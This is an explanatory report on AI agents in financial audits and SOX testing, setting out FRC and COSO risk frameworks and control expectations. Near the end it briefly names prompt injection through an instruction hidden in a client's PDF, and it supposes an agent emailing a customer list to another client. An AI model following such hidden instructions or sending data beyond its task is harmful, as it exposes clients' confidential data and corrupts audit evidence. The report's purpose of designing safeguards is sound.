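# AI agents in financial audits and SOX testing: their risks and the minimum controls

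## How audits and SOX testing work, and where AI agents enter

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts. Managers prepare the accounts and often have reasons to make them look good, so investors and lenders want someone independent to check the figures against evidence. The auditor gathers that evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. The opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, because the auditor examines only part of the records and tolerates errors too small to matter.

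An engagement is the audit of one company for one period. It runs from planning and risk assessment through fieldwork to a conclusion and a report. In fieldwork, staff read the client's records, test them and fill in workpapers, which record the work done, the evidence examined and the conclusions reached. Fieldwork takes up much of the effort, as Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) note in *FinancialAuditBench*, a test of AI agents on audit tasks from six invented companies. Agents can now do a good deal of the fieldwork.

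### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in July 2002, after accounting scandals led to restated accounts and bankruptcies. The Act directed attention to the processes companies use to produce their accounts. Accountants call these processes internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). They include requiring a second signature on large payments, comparing the ledger with the bank balance each month, and restricting who may log in to the accounting system. Four bodies set or shape the rules in this field.

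- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US listed companies and writes the rules that put SOX into effect.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the audits of those companies and inspects the firms, under the SEC's supervision; its new quality control standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 after a final SEC approval in November, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.
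- The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and sets auditing standards in the United Kingdom.
- COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations, publishes the framework against which most US companies judge their controls; it dates from the early 1990s, according to the PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*.

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that they know of no material untruth in it, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious faults. Section 404(a) (*15 USC 7262*) requires management to assess each year whether ICFR was effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires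 the external auditor to attest to that assessment and report on it.

Section 404(b) broadly applies to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares, with exemptions for low-revenue and recently listed companies. In May 2026 the SEC, in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion and exempting newly listed companies for at least five years. According to *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, by the lawyers Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, the proposal would newly exempt almost 27% of all reporting companies, or about 60% of those that now need the auditor's attestation. These companies would still have to assess their own controls under Section 404(a). Investors in about four in five listed companies would then have only management's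 word on the controls, so the quality of management's own testing would matter more.

Three groups do the testing. The external auditor belongs to a separate firm and must be independent of the company. Management's testers, usually a SOX team in the finance department or hired contractors, collect the evidence for the 404(a) assessment. Internal auditors are company employees, but they normally report to the audit committee and cover much more than financial reporting. In many companies they also do the SOX testing.

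*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of ICFR, allows the external auditor to use the work of internal auditors and other company testers. The extent depends on the testers' competence and objectivity, and the auditor must do more of the work directly as the risk associated with the control rises. A test that a company's AI agent ran in August can therefore support the external auditor's opinion in February.

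### Following a receivable to the bank

Suppose a manufacturer closes its year on 31 December with $40 million of receivables, money that customers owe for goods. By printing that figure, management makes several claims at once. Auditors call such claims assertions, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five kinds:

- existence or occurrence (the debts are real);
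- completeness (none is missing);
- valuation or allocation (the amounts are right);
- rights and obligations (the company owns the claims);
- presentation and disclosure (the accounts classify and describe them properly).

Each kind of misstatement needs its own evidence. An auditor who worries about invented sales tests existence. For example, a customer's payment in January is good evidence that the customer owed the money in December.

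The auditor starts by asking the client for a list of unpaid invoices at year-end, the invoices themselves, shipping records, and bank statements for the first weeks of the new year. The auditor first checks that the list adds up to the figure in the ledger. This auditor then selects every invoice over a set amount and draws a sample from the rest. A sample is a part of a population that the auditor tests to draw a conclusion about the whole. The large invoices are not a sample because the auditor picked them for their size, so errors among them cannot be projected onto the others.

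The amount depends on materiality, the point at which an error's size or nature would probably influence a reasonable investor. If the auditor sets materiality at $2 million for the whole company, one wrong invoice for $300 hardly matters, but the same mistake in a tenth of the sampled invoices might.

The auditor then looks for each invoice's deposit on the bank statement and compares the payer, amount and date. The auditor also checks that the payment belongs to that invoice, not to a January sale to the same customer, and that the shipping record shows the goods left before the year ended. Auditors call this vouching, which means working from the ledger back to the evidence. To test completeness, they work in the other direction, from shipping records to the ledger.

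The auditor must also check the bank statement itself. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is ordinarily more reliable than the company's own records, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is ordinarily more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. So a statement that comes straight from the bank is better than a PDF from the client's finance department, which somebody could have edited. An auditor who relies on the PDF must find out where the company got it and how the company handled it, then test either the document for changes or the controls over it. This requirement is new and applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from the Wisconsin Institute of CPAs (WICPA).

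The company's own report of cash received is weaker still because the client wrote it, even though it may show the same customers and amounts as the bank statement. Huang and colleagues found agents vouching receivables to this kind of report. The mistake is easy to miss because every line in the workpaper has a match beside it.

An item that fails the test is an exception, for example when no payment arrived or the payment was smaller than the invoice. The auditor asks the client why and looks for other evidence, such as a written confirmation direct from the customer. If the exception proves to be an error, the auditor uses the sample to estimate the error in the untested invoices and compares the total error with materiality. The preparer records all of this in the workpaper and signs it, and a more senior auditor then reviews and signs it.

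### Testing a quarterly access review

The second procedure tests a control rather than an amount of money. Every three months, the manufacturer's head of accounting receives a list of everyone who can log in to the ledger system and their permissions, and marks those who no longer need access. The IT department then closes their accounts. This review is an IT general control, meaning a control over access to, changes to, or operation of the systems that other controls depend on. Software that blocks payments without an approved order offers little protection if a former employee can still log in and turn off the block.

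The tester first assesses whether the review's design would prevent or catch errors or fraud that could cause a material misstatement, assuming a person with the right authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. A review of a list of user names without their permissions would fail this test, even if someone faithfully completed it every quarter. The tester then checks whether the control operated as designed.

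To test the quarterly access review, the tester typically picks two of the four quarters. The tester requests the user list, proof of how IT extracted it (a filter could have dropped some accounts), the reviewer's dated decisions, and the records of the removals. The tester then checks that every account has a decision, that the head of accounting did not approve their own access, and that the accounts marked for removal were removed. The PCAOB ranks kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. To re-perform the access review, the tester compares the personnel department's list of leavers with the open accounts.

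Suppose the reviewer marked a departed accountant for removal in April and the account was still open in August. That is an exception (the PCAOB's word for it in a test of controls is "deviation"). It does not settle the matter, since a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. The tester finds out why it happened and may test more quarters. If the fault is real, it goes on a scale with three grades:

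- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time in the normal course of their work.
- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but serious enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting.
- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through.

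The grade depends on what could go wrong and how large the misstatement could be, whether or not one occurred. If the departed accountant's account could only view reports, the deficiency is probably minor. If it could post entries to the ledger and nobody reviews such entries, the deficiency may be a material weakness, although a precise enough review elsewhere could compensate. Management cannot call ICFR effective if there is even one material weakness. The boundaries between grades are matters of judgement. Fieldguide, an audit software vendor, points out that the definition of a significant deficiency contains no fixed threshold.

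### What an agent adds

Audit and SOX teams have automated parts of this work for years, mostly with scripted bots, which follow fixed instructions such as opening a folder, reading a column and comparing it with another. *Seize the future* (2025), a paper by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, explains why many of these projects disappointed. Building and deploying an automated test for one control could take 50 hours or more, while a person could test that control in about ten. A small change in the format of the evidence would often break the automated test the next time it ran.

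A chatbot can handle changes in format, but it only produces an answer. Someone still has to fetch the user list, paste it in and copy the result into the workpaper. In KPMG's example, a chatbot drafts an email to a control owner, but the tester has to open the mail program, look up the address, paste in the text and send it. An agent can do all of these steps, or stop before sending if the tester wants to read the message first.

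An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses some of the steps and tools itself. It makes a plan and changes it when a step fails. It calls tools, such as a search, a program or another application. It keeps state, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. It can also write to files and systems, so its mistakes can reach a workpaper or a database before anyone has read them.

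An agent's setup can be simple. Huang and colleagues gave each model one tool, for running commands on a computer, along with a folder of client files (179 on average), a blank workpaper and an instruction to complete it. The model issued a command, read the result and chose the next one, for up to 200 calls, until it had saved the finished spreadsheet. The example instruction in their paper names the folders to use but leaves the agent to find the right document. A script usually stops at an unfamiliar document, whereas an agent will probably find a way to continue. That is useful if somebody has renamed a column, but dangerous if the right evidence is missing.

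Both sample procedures contain many steps of this kind.

| Step | Receivable | Access review |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Request the invoice list and bank statements; chase missing files | Extract the user list; fetch the reviewer's decisions |
| Select | Apply the approved sampling method | Pick the quarters under the approved method |
| Test | Match each invoice to a deposit and a shipment | Compare leavers with open accounts; check dates and removals |
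| Follow up | Draft questions about unmatched items | Draft questions about late removals |
| Record | Fill in the workpaper and propose a conclusion | Fill in the workpaper and propose a conclusion |

People still judge what an exception means and sign off. *Agentic AI*, an article by EY, another of the four firms, describes a larger setup in which several agents take in client transactions daily, reconcile them, request evidence from the client's systems and pass only unresolved items to the audit team, while auditors keep the authority to approve. Both firms have an interest in the technology, and neither publication gives an error rate, so the publications are better evidence of what firms intend to build than of how well it works.

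KPMG acknowledges that testing controls at scale remains among the hardest jobs for agents, partly because controls and their evidence vary so much, and partly because some tests depend on how carefully a person reviewed something. For example, a head of accounting's signature doesn't show whether they approved 400 accounts in three minutes or spent the afternoon on them.

### Three places for an agent

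This report covers the AI agents that external auditors use and those that management uses for testing. The external auditor's agent works for the audit firm, on records from a client whose staff may have reasons to mislead the auditor. Management's testing agent works for the company and often has deeper access to its systems.

An agent can also work inside the company's accounting process, matching payments to invoices or carrying out the access review itself. KPMG suggests this may be the better investment, since performing a control often takes far longer than testing it. Such an agent is part of what the auditor examines, and this report covers it only where a tester's agent interacts with it, for instance by accepting its output as evidence.

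The separation is easy to lose in practice. KPMG's examples for SOX teams include an agent that compares server settings with the required ones, logs any difference and resets the server. The comparison is a test, but the reset is part of operating the company's own control. A tester who later relies on the agent's log is therefore relying on the agent's check of its own work.

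## Classifying risks by how audit quality fails: the UK regulator's approach

The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, classifies the risks of AI tools by how they could make an audit worse. The tool may get something wrong, the auditor may misuse a sound result, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards. The FRC published this scheme in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* on 30 March 2026. The guidance is for the central teams that develop a firm's AI tools and write its methodology, the manual that the firm's auditors follow.

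According to the FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance was meant to codify good practice and build confidence in AI. The regulator was not reacting to a run of faulty AI-assisted audits. A working group with members from eight audit firms helped to develop the guidance, according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. The guidance does not bind US auditors or SOX teams, but they can borrow the classification because little of it depends on UK law.

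It followed two FRC publications from June 2025. *AI in audit* (2025) contains a worked example of AI in fraud testing and advice on what firms should document. The *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how the six largest UK firms approve new technology for audits. None of these documents adds a requirement to the existing standards.

### The three risks

A deficient output is wrong or incomplete in itself, regardless of who reads it. For example, an agent testing the manufacturer's receivables produces a deficient output if it records a payment that does not appear on any bank statement.

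Misuse occurs when a tool's output is sound but the auditor uses it wrongly. One cause is misunderstanding the output. The FRC gives the example of a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. An auditor can also misunderstand the methodology, for instance by treating a risk-assessment tool's suggestions as the finished assessment when the firm meant auditors to consider them in making their own.

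When the methodology is non-compliant, the audit fails to meet the standards even though the tool works and the auditor follows the manual. Any change of procedure can cause this, but the FRC thinks AI may make it more likely because the new evidence is hard to compare with the old. Suppose auditors used to check 60 of the manufacturer's invoices against statements direct from the bank, and an agent now compares all 4,000 with documents from the client. That covers every invoice, but each match is weaker evidence because it relies on the client's documents rather than the bank's. There may be no way to compare the two methods numerically. The FRC does not require the new evidence to be as persuasive as the old, so long as the methodology does not overstate it and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

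The classification is useful mainly because it shows who has to fix the problem. For example, training auditors will not stop the software from misreading scanned invoices, and auditors can still rely on weak evidence with a better model if the manual allows it.

### Where deficient outputs come from

The FRC divides the causes of deficient output into faults in the system and faults in what the system receives while it runs. System faults can lie in the language model, in other components, or in the way components combine. The regulator lists five kinds of deficiency in a language model's output, illustrated here from the two sample procedures:

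- Hallucination is fabricated information, such as a deposit that never happened.
- Omission leaves out something that belongs in the output, such as a departed accountant's open account.
- Distortion misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications. A customer's right to return goods until March becomes "standard return terms".
- Faulty reasoning produces an unsupported conclusion, such as that a debt was real because the company's own cash report lists it.
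- Inconsistency is an unexplained contradiction, within one output or with an earlier one. The agent treats a ten-day delay in closing an account as an exception in one quarter and passes the same delay in the next.

The regulator attributes these deficiencies to limited computing effort and four limits of language models: they lack true understanding, depend on their training data, have finite capacity, and can consider only a limited amount of text at once. The claim about understanding is contestable, but the classification does not depend on it, because a reviewer can find an invented deposit without deciding whether the model understands what it writes.

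In an agent, one language model usually acts as the orchestrator, which plans and coordinates the work. The FRC says an orchestrator can have up to four responsibilities and describes one way each could fail. Any of the five deficiencies could affect any of these responsibilities.

| Responsibility | How it can fail | In the receivables test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the goal | Omits part of it | Checks amounts but never checks that the goods left before year-end |
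| Design the work programme | Reasons badly about the steps needed | Plans to match invoices to the client's cash report |
| Integrate the results | Invents a conclusion and attributes it to another component | Reports that the matching step cleared all 60 invoices when it cleared 57 |
| Manage iteration and feedback | Loses the original meaning as it compresses its instructions to save space | "Find a bank deposit for each invoice" shrinks to "find support for each invoice" |

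Designers can reduce these risks by fixing the work programme in advance, so that the orchestrator only carries it out. This makes the system less flexible, and flexibility is much of the reason for using an agent.

The other components are more ordinary software, such as text recognition, database connectors, calculators, anomaly detectors and links to email. If text recognition reads $13,400 as $18,400 on a scanned invoice, the agent may report a false exception even if its reasoning is correct. The workflow engine decides which component runs next, which tools are available and what prompt each model receives. The FRC counts a badly written built-in prompt as a fault of this component, even if the software executes it exactly.

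Combination risk covers errors that arise between components. Amplification occurs when later steps magnify a small error. An agent that assigns one customer the wrong payment terms may then misjudge every invoice to that customer. Information distortion can happen even when every component works as it should. For example, if a document is summarised and the summary is then summarised again, each version may be fair to the one before it, but an important condition may be lost by the third. Interface risk arises when components fail to communicate as intended. For example, a UK bank file writes 3 January as 03/01, but the matching component reads the month first and dates a valid payment 1 March.

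### What people and documents feed into the system

Human input includes the task, the supporting material, the settings, and the decisions a person makes when the agent stops for approval. In one of the FRC's examples, which could also describe SOX testing, an auditor asks a tool to judge a series of controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses the controls share, so the overall verdict may be too favourable even though every individual judgement is right. For example, the tool would pass five controls that all depend on one administrator's login.

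A tool given only a vague instruction to summarise a long document may shorten every part equally, including the few pages that matter to the audit. A prior-year memo can introduce outdated facts. A human approver may lack the technical knowledge to decide, or may trust the tool too readily.

Information quality concerns the sources the system consults on its own, such as policies, earlier workpapers, client databases, accounting standards and web pages. If the firm's library holds both last year's version of a standard and the current one, even a sound model can retrieve and apply the outdated version.

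The branches overlap. Huang and colleagues saw agents vouch receivables to a client's cash report instead of the bank statement. The cause could be faulty reasoning, a bad work programme, an incomplete instruction or a poorly catalogued folder, and each needs a different repair. Because two firms could reasonably put the same failure under different headings, the scheme is better as a set of questions to ask after an error than as a way of counting errors.

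### Four groups of mitigation

Against deficient output the FRC sets four groups of measures: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Designers first decide which work the agent will do and which people will keep. They can then split a large task into smaller ones, have a second model criticise the first, give the system a calculator, and make it compare the final output with the original goal. They can also add fixed rules, such as requiring every output to cite its source or requiring the agent to stop for authorisation before using certain tools. Requiring the system to record its goal and main intermediate results helps keep its instructions from drifting.

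The regulator advises designers to split the work so that a model has less to handle at a time, but also to remove unnecessary steps, because every extra step is another opportunity for amplification or distortion. Only testing can show how many steps are best for a given task.

Certification is a firm's process for establishing that a tool works as intended for a stated use before engagement teams may use it. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case, not in general. The same language model might compare dates reliably but judge a complicated revenue contract badly. The FRC's factsheet warns of a related misuse, in which someone relies on plausible-looking output from a tool built for a different task. Firms may define a use broadly and certify less often, but each certification then has to cover more.

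The certifiers examine the system's inputs, design and outputs. They can rarely examine a bought model's training data or internal logic, so testing the outputs matters more than it does for ordinary software. The tests should cover normal cases, edge cases, varied cases and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Before full certification, a firm can release the tool to a few teams, which often carry out the full conventional procedure alongside it.

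A certificate can go out of date, so the FRC suggests that a firm may recertify after a material change in performance or use, after observed problems, after a change in standards or policy, or after a certain time. But a firm may not know whether a vendor's update has materially changed performance until it reruns at least some of the tests. A practical answer is to keep a fixed set of test cases and run it at every update.

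The evidence on how well firms certify their audit technology is mixed and somewhat old. In 2024 the FRC found that all six of the largest firms had a certification process, though some had no formal written policy for it. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, and the firms generally relied on each tool's owner to notice when it needed recertifying. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which the regulator praised, though three years is a long time for a language model. The firms were still planning the changes that AI tools would require. None formally measured whether its tools improved audit quality.

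A firm uses education and governance to control who may use a tool, when, and how. It can let auditors write their own prompts or restrict them to a library of tested ones. The FRC would expect tighter rules where, for example, testing covered only a few prompts, small changes in wording alter the result, or reviewers cannot reliably spot the tool's errors.

The regulator distinguishes human review, in which a competent person examines the final output, from human oversight, in which a person checks intermediate results or authorises the next step. Reviewers may need to form their own view first, for instance by listing the risks they see before reading the tool's list.

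These measures do less to reduce the other two risks, misuse and non-compliant methodology. Training and outputs that include explanations reduce misuse. The people who write the manual should work with the tool's developers from the start to avoid a non-compliant methodology, and certification can check the method against the standards.

### Trading one safeguard for another

The FRC lets firms do more of one kind of mitigation and less of another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to what will happen on an engagement, and review may have to be heavier. *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, by the audit software vendor DataSnipper, reports a talk by Ramana McConnon, the regulator's head of assurance technology. McConnon told firms that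 if they plan very thorough review, "you can probably tolerate a greater degree of errors" in testing, and fewer if they plan lighter review.

Human review can make up for a less accurate tool only if the reviewer catches enough of its errors. In a hypothetical case, a tool errs on five items in 100. If the reviewer catches four of the five errors, one remains, the same number as with an unreviewed tool that errs on one item in 100. If the reviewer catches only one, four remain. Firms seldom know this catch rate, and it is probably lowest for the errors that look most like correct work. For instance, a reviewer who only looks for missing matches will pass a workpaper that vouches to the wrong report.

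A firm that wants to cut testing because people will review the tool's output should therefore also test the reviewers by planting the kinds of errors the tool makes. Otherwise it would be relying on review without having measured whether reviewers catch those errors.

### Three worked examples

The FRC's 2025 guidance gives an example of testing journals, the entries that record transactions in the ledger, where fraud is often hidden. A firm combines an AI model that finds unusual entries with fixed rules that flag suspicious account combinations, because a fraud repeated often enough no longer looks unusual. On one audit, the model flags several journals whose values are rare for their description and time of posting, but the values are correct. The team then realises that the journals the model did not flag may be the unusual ones. It checks those too and finds that their descriptions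 are wrong, although the transactions are genuine. If the team had checked only the flagged journals, it would have missed this error in the data the model relied on.

The first of the FRC's two 2026 examples is a tool that summarises board minutes to help the auditor assess risk. The software divides the minutes into passages with fixed identifiers. The model summarises each meeting, identifies themes across all the meetings, and combines the two results, citing a passage for every statement. The prompts tell it to include anything doubtful. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of various sizes and sectors but does not demand perfect accuracy. It requires auditors to use prewritten prompts.

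The auditor still has to read the minutes, which makes the example very safe but limits how much time the tool can save. The tool helps the auditor read with more focus and perhaps notice a theme they would have missed. The hypothetical firm considers a more complex system with lighter review but doubts that current models would be consistent enough. It would also have tolerated fewer errors in certification if nobody had to read the source. The remaining danger is that an auditor treats the summary as a full account of the company's year and skips other work. The firm addresses this through training. It rates the methodology risk as low because its existing procedure stays in place.

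In the second example, the auditor relies far more on the tool. Auditors testing revenue often examine a selection of contracts, and this tool selects the ones most likely to contain errors. It divides each contract into passages, and the model extracts any that may indicate risk. Some indicators are simple, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term. A separate prompt evaluates each indicator that needs judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A calculator turns the indicators into a score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

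| What could go wrong | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong content | Audit and accounting specialists advise on it; the firm tests it on contracts from different sectors |
| The model extracts too little or too much | It must cite passages; extraction and evaluation are separate steps; it asks a person when unsure |
| The model misjudges the risk in a passage | It can consult selected technical guidance; certifiers include deliberately ambiguous cases |
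| The weights or the threshold are wrong | Specialists set them; certifiers try real and hypothetical combinations |

No one checks the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor considers only whether the selection fits what the team knows about the company, and stays alert for signs of trouble while testing the chosen contracts. The hypothetical firm starts with the assurance it needs on revenue, subtracts what other procedures will provide, and works out how well the tool must select contracts to supply the rest. If the tool extracts or evaluates imperfectly, the firm can lower the selection threshold and test more contracts.

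This is a sensible way to set an error tolerance, but it has two weak points. First, the model requests help only when it detects its own uncertainty, and according to the same guidance, models can sound confident when they are wrong. The ambiguous test cases address this only for the kinds of ambiguity the certifiers thought of. Second, auditors cannot project results from the high-scoring contracts onto those below the threshold, just as they cannot project results from invoices picked for their size onto the rest. The FRC recognises the danger that auditors will feel no responsibility for the contracts the tool did not select, and again proposes training as the answer.

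Neither of the 2026 examples involves an agent with much freedom. The minutes tool is not agentic, and the contract tool works within a sequence that people designed from beginning to end. The guidance therefore has no worked example for the orchestrator's risks, the newest part of its classification. A firm that wants to give an agent a folder, a blank workpaper and a command line, as Huang and colleagues did, will find descriptions of the possible failures but no example of how to address them.

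### Can a less reliable tool make a safer audit?

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The FRC argues that a firm may accept a procedure with a higher risk of deficient output if it is so much better when it works that expected audit risk still falls.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that a conventional test would detect a material error in revenue 70% of the time. An AI procedure detects it 90% of the time when its output is sound, but only 30% of the time when the output is deficient. If a share *d* of outputs is deficient, the AI procedure's overall detection rate is 0.9(1 − *d*) + 0.3*d*, or 0.9 − 0.6*d*. With one output in ten deficient, the rate is 84%, clearly better than the conventional test. With four in ten, it is 66%, which is worse. The two rates are equal when a third of the outputs are deficient.

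The argument is valid, and it corrects the common but unfair comparison of a fallible tool with a perfect auditor, since people misread contracts too. It is harder to apply, because a firm needs all three detection rates and the share of deficient outputs. Firms rarely know how often their conventional tests miss something, and the regulator concedes that a numerical comparison of the evidence may be impossible.

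A deficient output can also do harm beyond its own procedure. If the team cuts other work because of a false all-clear, detection in those cases might fall from 30 to 10 in 100, which would lower the break-even share from a third to a quarter. Errors may also cluster, because a flaw in a shared tool can affect every engagement that uses it in the same year, while one auditor's blind spot affects only that auditor's engagements. The average risk per audit could fall while the chance of many simultaneous failures rises, which a calculation for a single engagement would not show.

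The argument can therefore justify a tool only if the firm has evidence for the comparison. The natural source of that evidence is the limited release in which teams run both procedures in full, provided the firm records what each procedure found and missed. According to the FRC's 2024 account, the largest firms were not yet measuring how their tools affected audit quality.

### Judgement or a fixed list

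According to DataSnipper, firms most often asked the regulator how much review is appropriate and how accurate a tool must be, and the regulator gave no number for either. There is a good case for not setting one. A 95% accuracy rule would be needlessly strict for the minutes tool, whose user reads the source, and possibly too lax for the contract tool, whose classifications nobody checks one by one. A detailed list of requirements would also go out of date quickly, and firms might meet it without asking whether the evidence was good.

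Lawyers are already turning the guidance into a list. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the mitigations to firms as a "useful checklist". Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, list the records they expect the regulator to want in an investigation, including records of why the firm chose the tool, how it tested the tool, what review took place and why the team trusted the result. A firm that relies on its own judgement today may not learn what the minimum was until after an audit has failed.

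Commercial pressure can also affect a firm's judgement, because the firm decides how much review is enough and saves money by reviewing less. A short list of mandatory activities would limit that temptation and still let firms judge how much of each to do. The FRC comes close to such a list when it suggests that some activity from each of its four groups "may be appropriate for all tools", but "may be" leaves a firm free to decide otherwise. COSO, by contrast, ties minimum controls to what a system does.

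Small firms have the most reason to want firmer guidance. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay points out that the guidance assumes firms have specialist technology and methodology teams, which smaller firms lack. Pay is head of data analytics and technology at ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, wanted more on dealing with vendors, since most AI in audit comes as a feature added to an existing product. Clark also thought the guidance covered automation bias in far too little depth.

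The regulator has several replies. Its 2025 guidance gives separate advice on bought tools and lets a firm rely on independent assurance when the vendor will not share details. According to DataSnipper, McConnon accepted that the 2026 text is aimed too narrowly at developers, and suggested that a firm with an off-the-shelf product might do more review in place of testing. The regulator also runs a support programme for smaller firms, Building Capacity and Capability, and plans to use lessons from a separate sandbox for audit technology and AI, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

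These replies help only partly. Jones reports in *The risks and rewards of AI* that ICAEW expects independent assurance over such products to be hard to obtain in such a young market. Extra review uses up the time the tool was meant to save, and it places the greatest burden on staff at firms with the least support. The FRC found that some of the smaller firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers needed significant improvements in quality management. Vendor test results for specific uses, reported in a standard form, would probably help these firms more than further principles.

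### Risks outside the classification

The FRC deliberately leaves out cybersecurity, the gradual loss of human expertise, and cost. An audit regulator can reasonably limit its guidance to audit quality, and firms have other duties to protect client data. In practice, though, security is hard to separate from audit quality. If an agent follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a client's PDF, an attack known as prompt injection, the security failure also produces a deficient output. If a firm's audit and security teams each leave such attacks to the other, the firm has no defence against them.

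The regulator addressed independence separately in November 2026, when it issued further guidance on auditors who share insights from AI with the companies they audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). Sharing an insight may compromise the auditor's objectivity even though the insight may be correct and useful, especially if the work behind it was not part of the audit.

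A larger gap is that all three risks end in a poor audit, but an agent can do harm without causing one. For example, it could complete the receivables workpaper perfectly but also email the manufacturer's customer list to a contact at another client. The output is sound, the auditor uses it properly and the methodology meets the standards, so the event fits none of the three categories. Some of the same safeguards would prevent it, particularly requiring the agent to stop for approval before it sends anything. But a firm that chose its controls only by asking how the audit might fail would have no reason to add that requirement.

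## Setting minimum controls by what the system does: the COSO approach

COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types, based on the task the system performs, and lists the controls it expects for each. A company can compare its own controls with this list, whereas the FRC leaves the mix of safeguards to a firm's judgement. COSO's framework covers operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting, so an agent that emails a customer list to the wrong company has caused a control failure even if its workpaper has no errors.

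### The five components of internal control

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and staff, that gives reasonable assurance about its operations, reporting and compliance. The process has five components, which COSO divides into 17 principles. The manufacturer's quarterly access review involves all five:

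- The control environment consists of the standards, responsibilities and skills behind the controls. The head of accounting knows the review is their job and understands the permissions on the list.
- Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, including through fraud or change. Management recognises that a former employee with an open account could post false entries.
- Control activities are the actions that reduce those risks, here the review and the removal of accounts. They include general controls over technology.
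- Information and communication get the right facts to the right people. The reviewer receives a complete list, and IT receives the decisions in time.
- Monitoring activities check that all the components still work. Management's SOX testing belongs here.

Internal control is effective only if all five components are present in its design, continue to function in practice, and work together. A company with a major deficiency in any component cannot call its internal control effective.

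### Eight capabilities instead of a list of products

COSO applied the framework to generative AI in February 2026 in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026). Three of the five authors are accounting academics, and the other two work at EY and Meta. The paper keeps the framework's components and principles and explains how each applies to systems that generate content, including agents. It tells companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs validation, because these systems can produce wrong answers that sound confident.

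| Capability | Example in finance |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read discount terms from supplier contracts |
| Data transformation and integration | Combine several carriers' freight charges in one cost report |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Pull ledger data, reconcile it, assign follow-up tasks and compile a review package |
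| Judgement, forecasting and insight generation | Forecast cash flow |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Look for duplicate suppliers in the supplier file |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarise a new accounting standard |
| Human–AI collaboration | Help a person draft a letter to shareholders |

The COSO approach sorts AI systems by capability because product names and features change too quickly to base controls on. If a vendor adds automatic posting to an assistant that previously summarised documents, the product keeps its name but now needs the controls for transaction processing. The capability types also follow data from its source to a decision, so a company can see where an error might start and which later steps it would affect.

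An agent usually has several capabilities. The one testing the manufacturer's receivables extracts data from invoices, matches payments, coordinates the steps and proposes a conclusion, so it needs the controls for all four. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) warns that assessing every capability can still miss problems in the handoffs between them. For example, the extraction step might mark an amount as uncertain but pass it to the matching step without that mark.

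### What COSO expects for workflow orchestration

COSO's expectations for agents that coordinate work are mostly about routing, or deciding who or what handles each task next. They also cover segregation of duties, or dividing work so that nobody can both make an error and hide it. The right-hand column below applies each expectation to an agent that runs SOX tests.

| Component | Expected controls | Applied to a SOX testing agent |
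|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Assign a steward to each AI-driven workflow; define the approval that changes to autonomous flows require | The head of SOX testing owns the agent and decides who may change its sequence of steps |
| Risk assessment | Test routing in unusual scenarios; assess whether the AI's decisions create conflicts of duties | Try a case in which the usual reviewer also performed the control |
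| Control activities | Simulate routing changes before deployment; require several people to approve configuration changes; show users the reason for each routing decision | Run last quarter's tests through the new routing; show why a workpaper went to a particular reviewer |
| Information and communication | Notify the people affected when routing logic changes; keep clear escalation channels for disputes | Tell reviewers which workpapers they will now receive and whom to contact about a wrong assignment |
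| Monitoring activities | Audit routing outcomes for compliance; analyse trends in overrides and escalations | Check a sample of assignments each quarter; investigate if reviewers start to reassign more of them |

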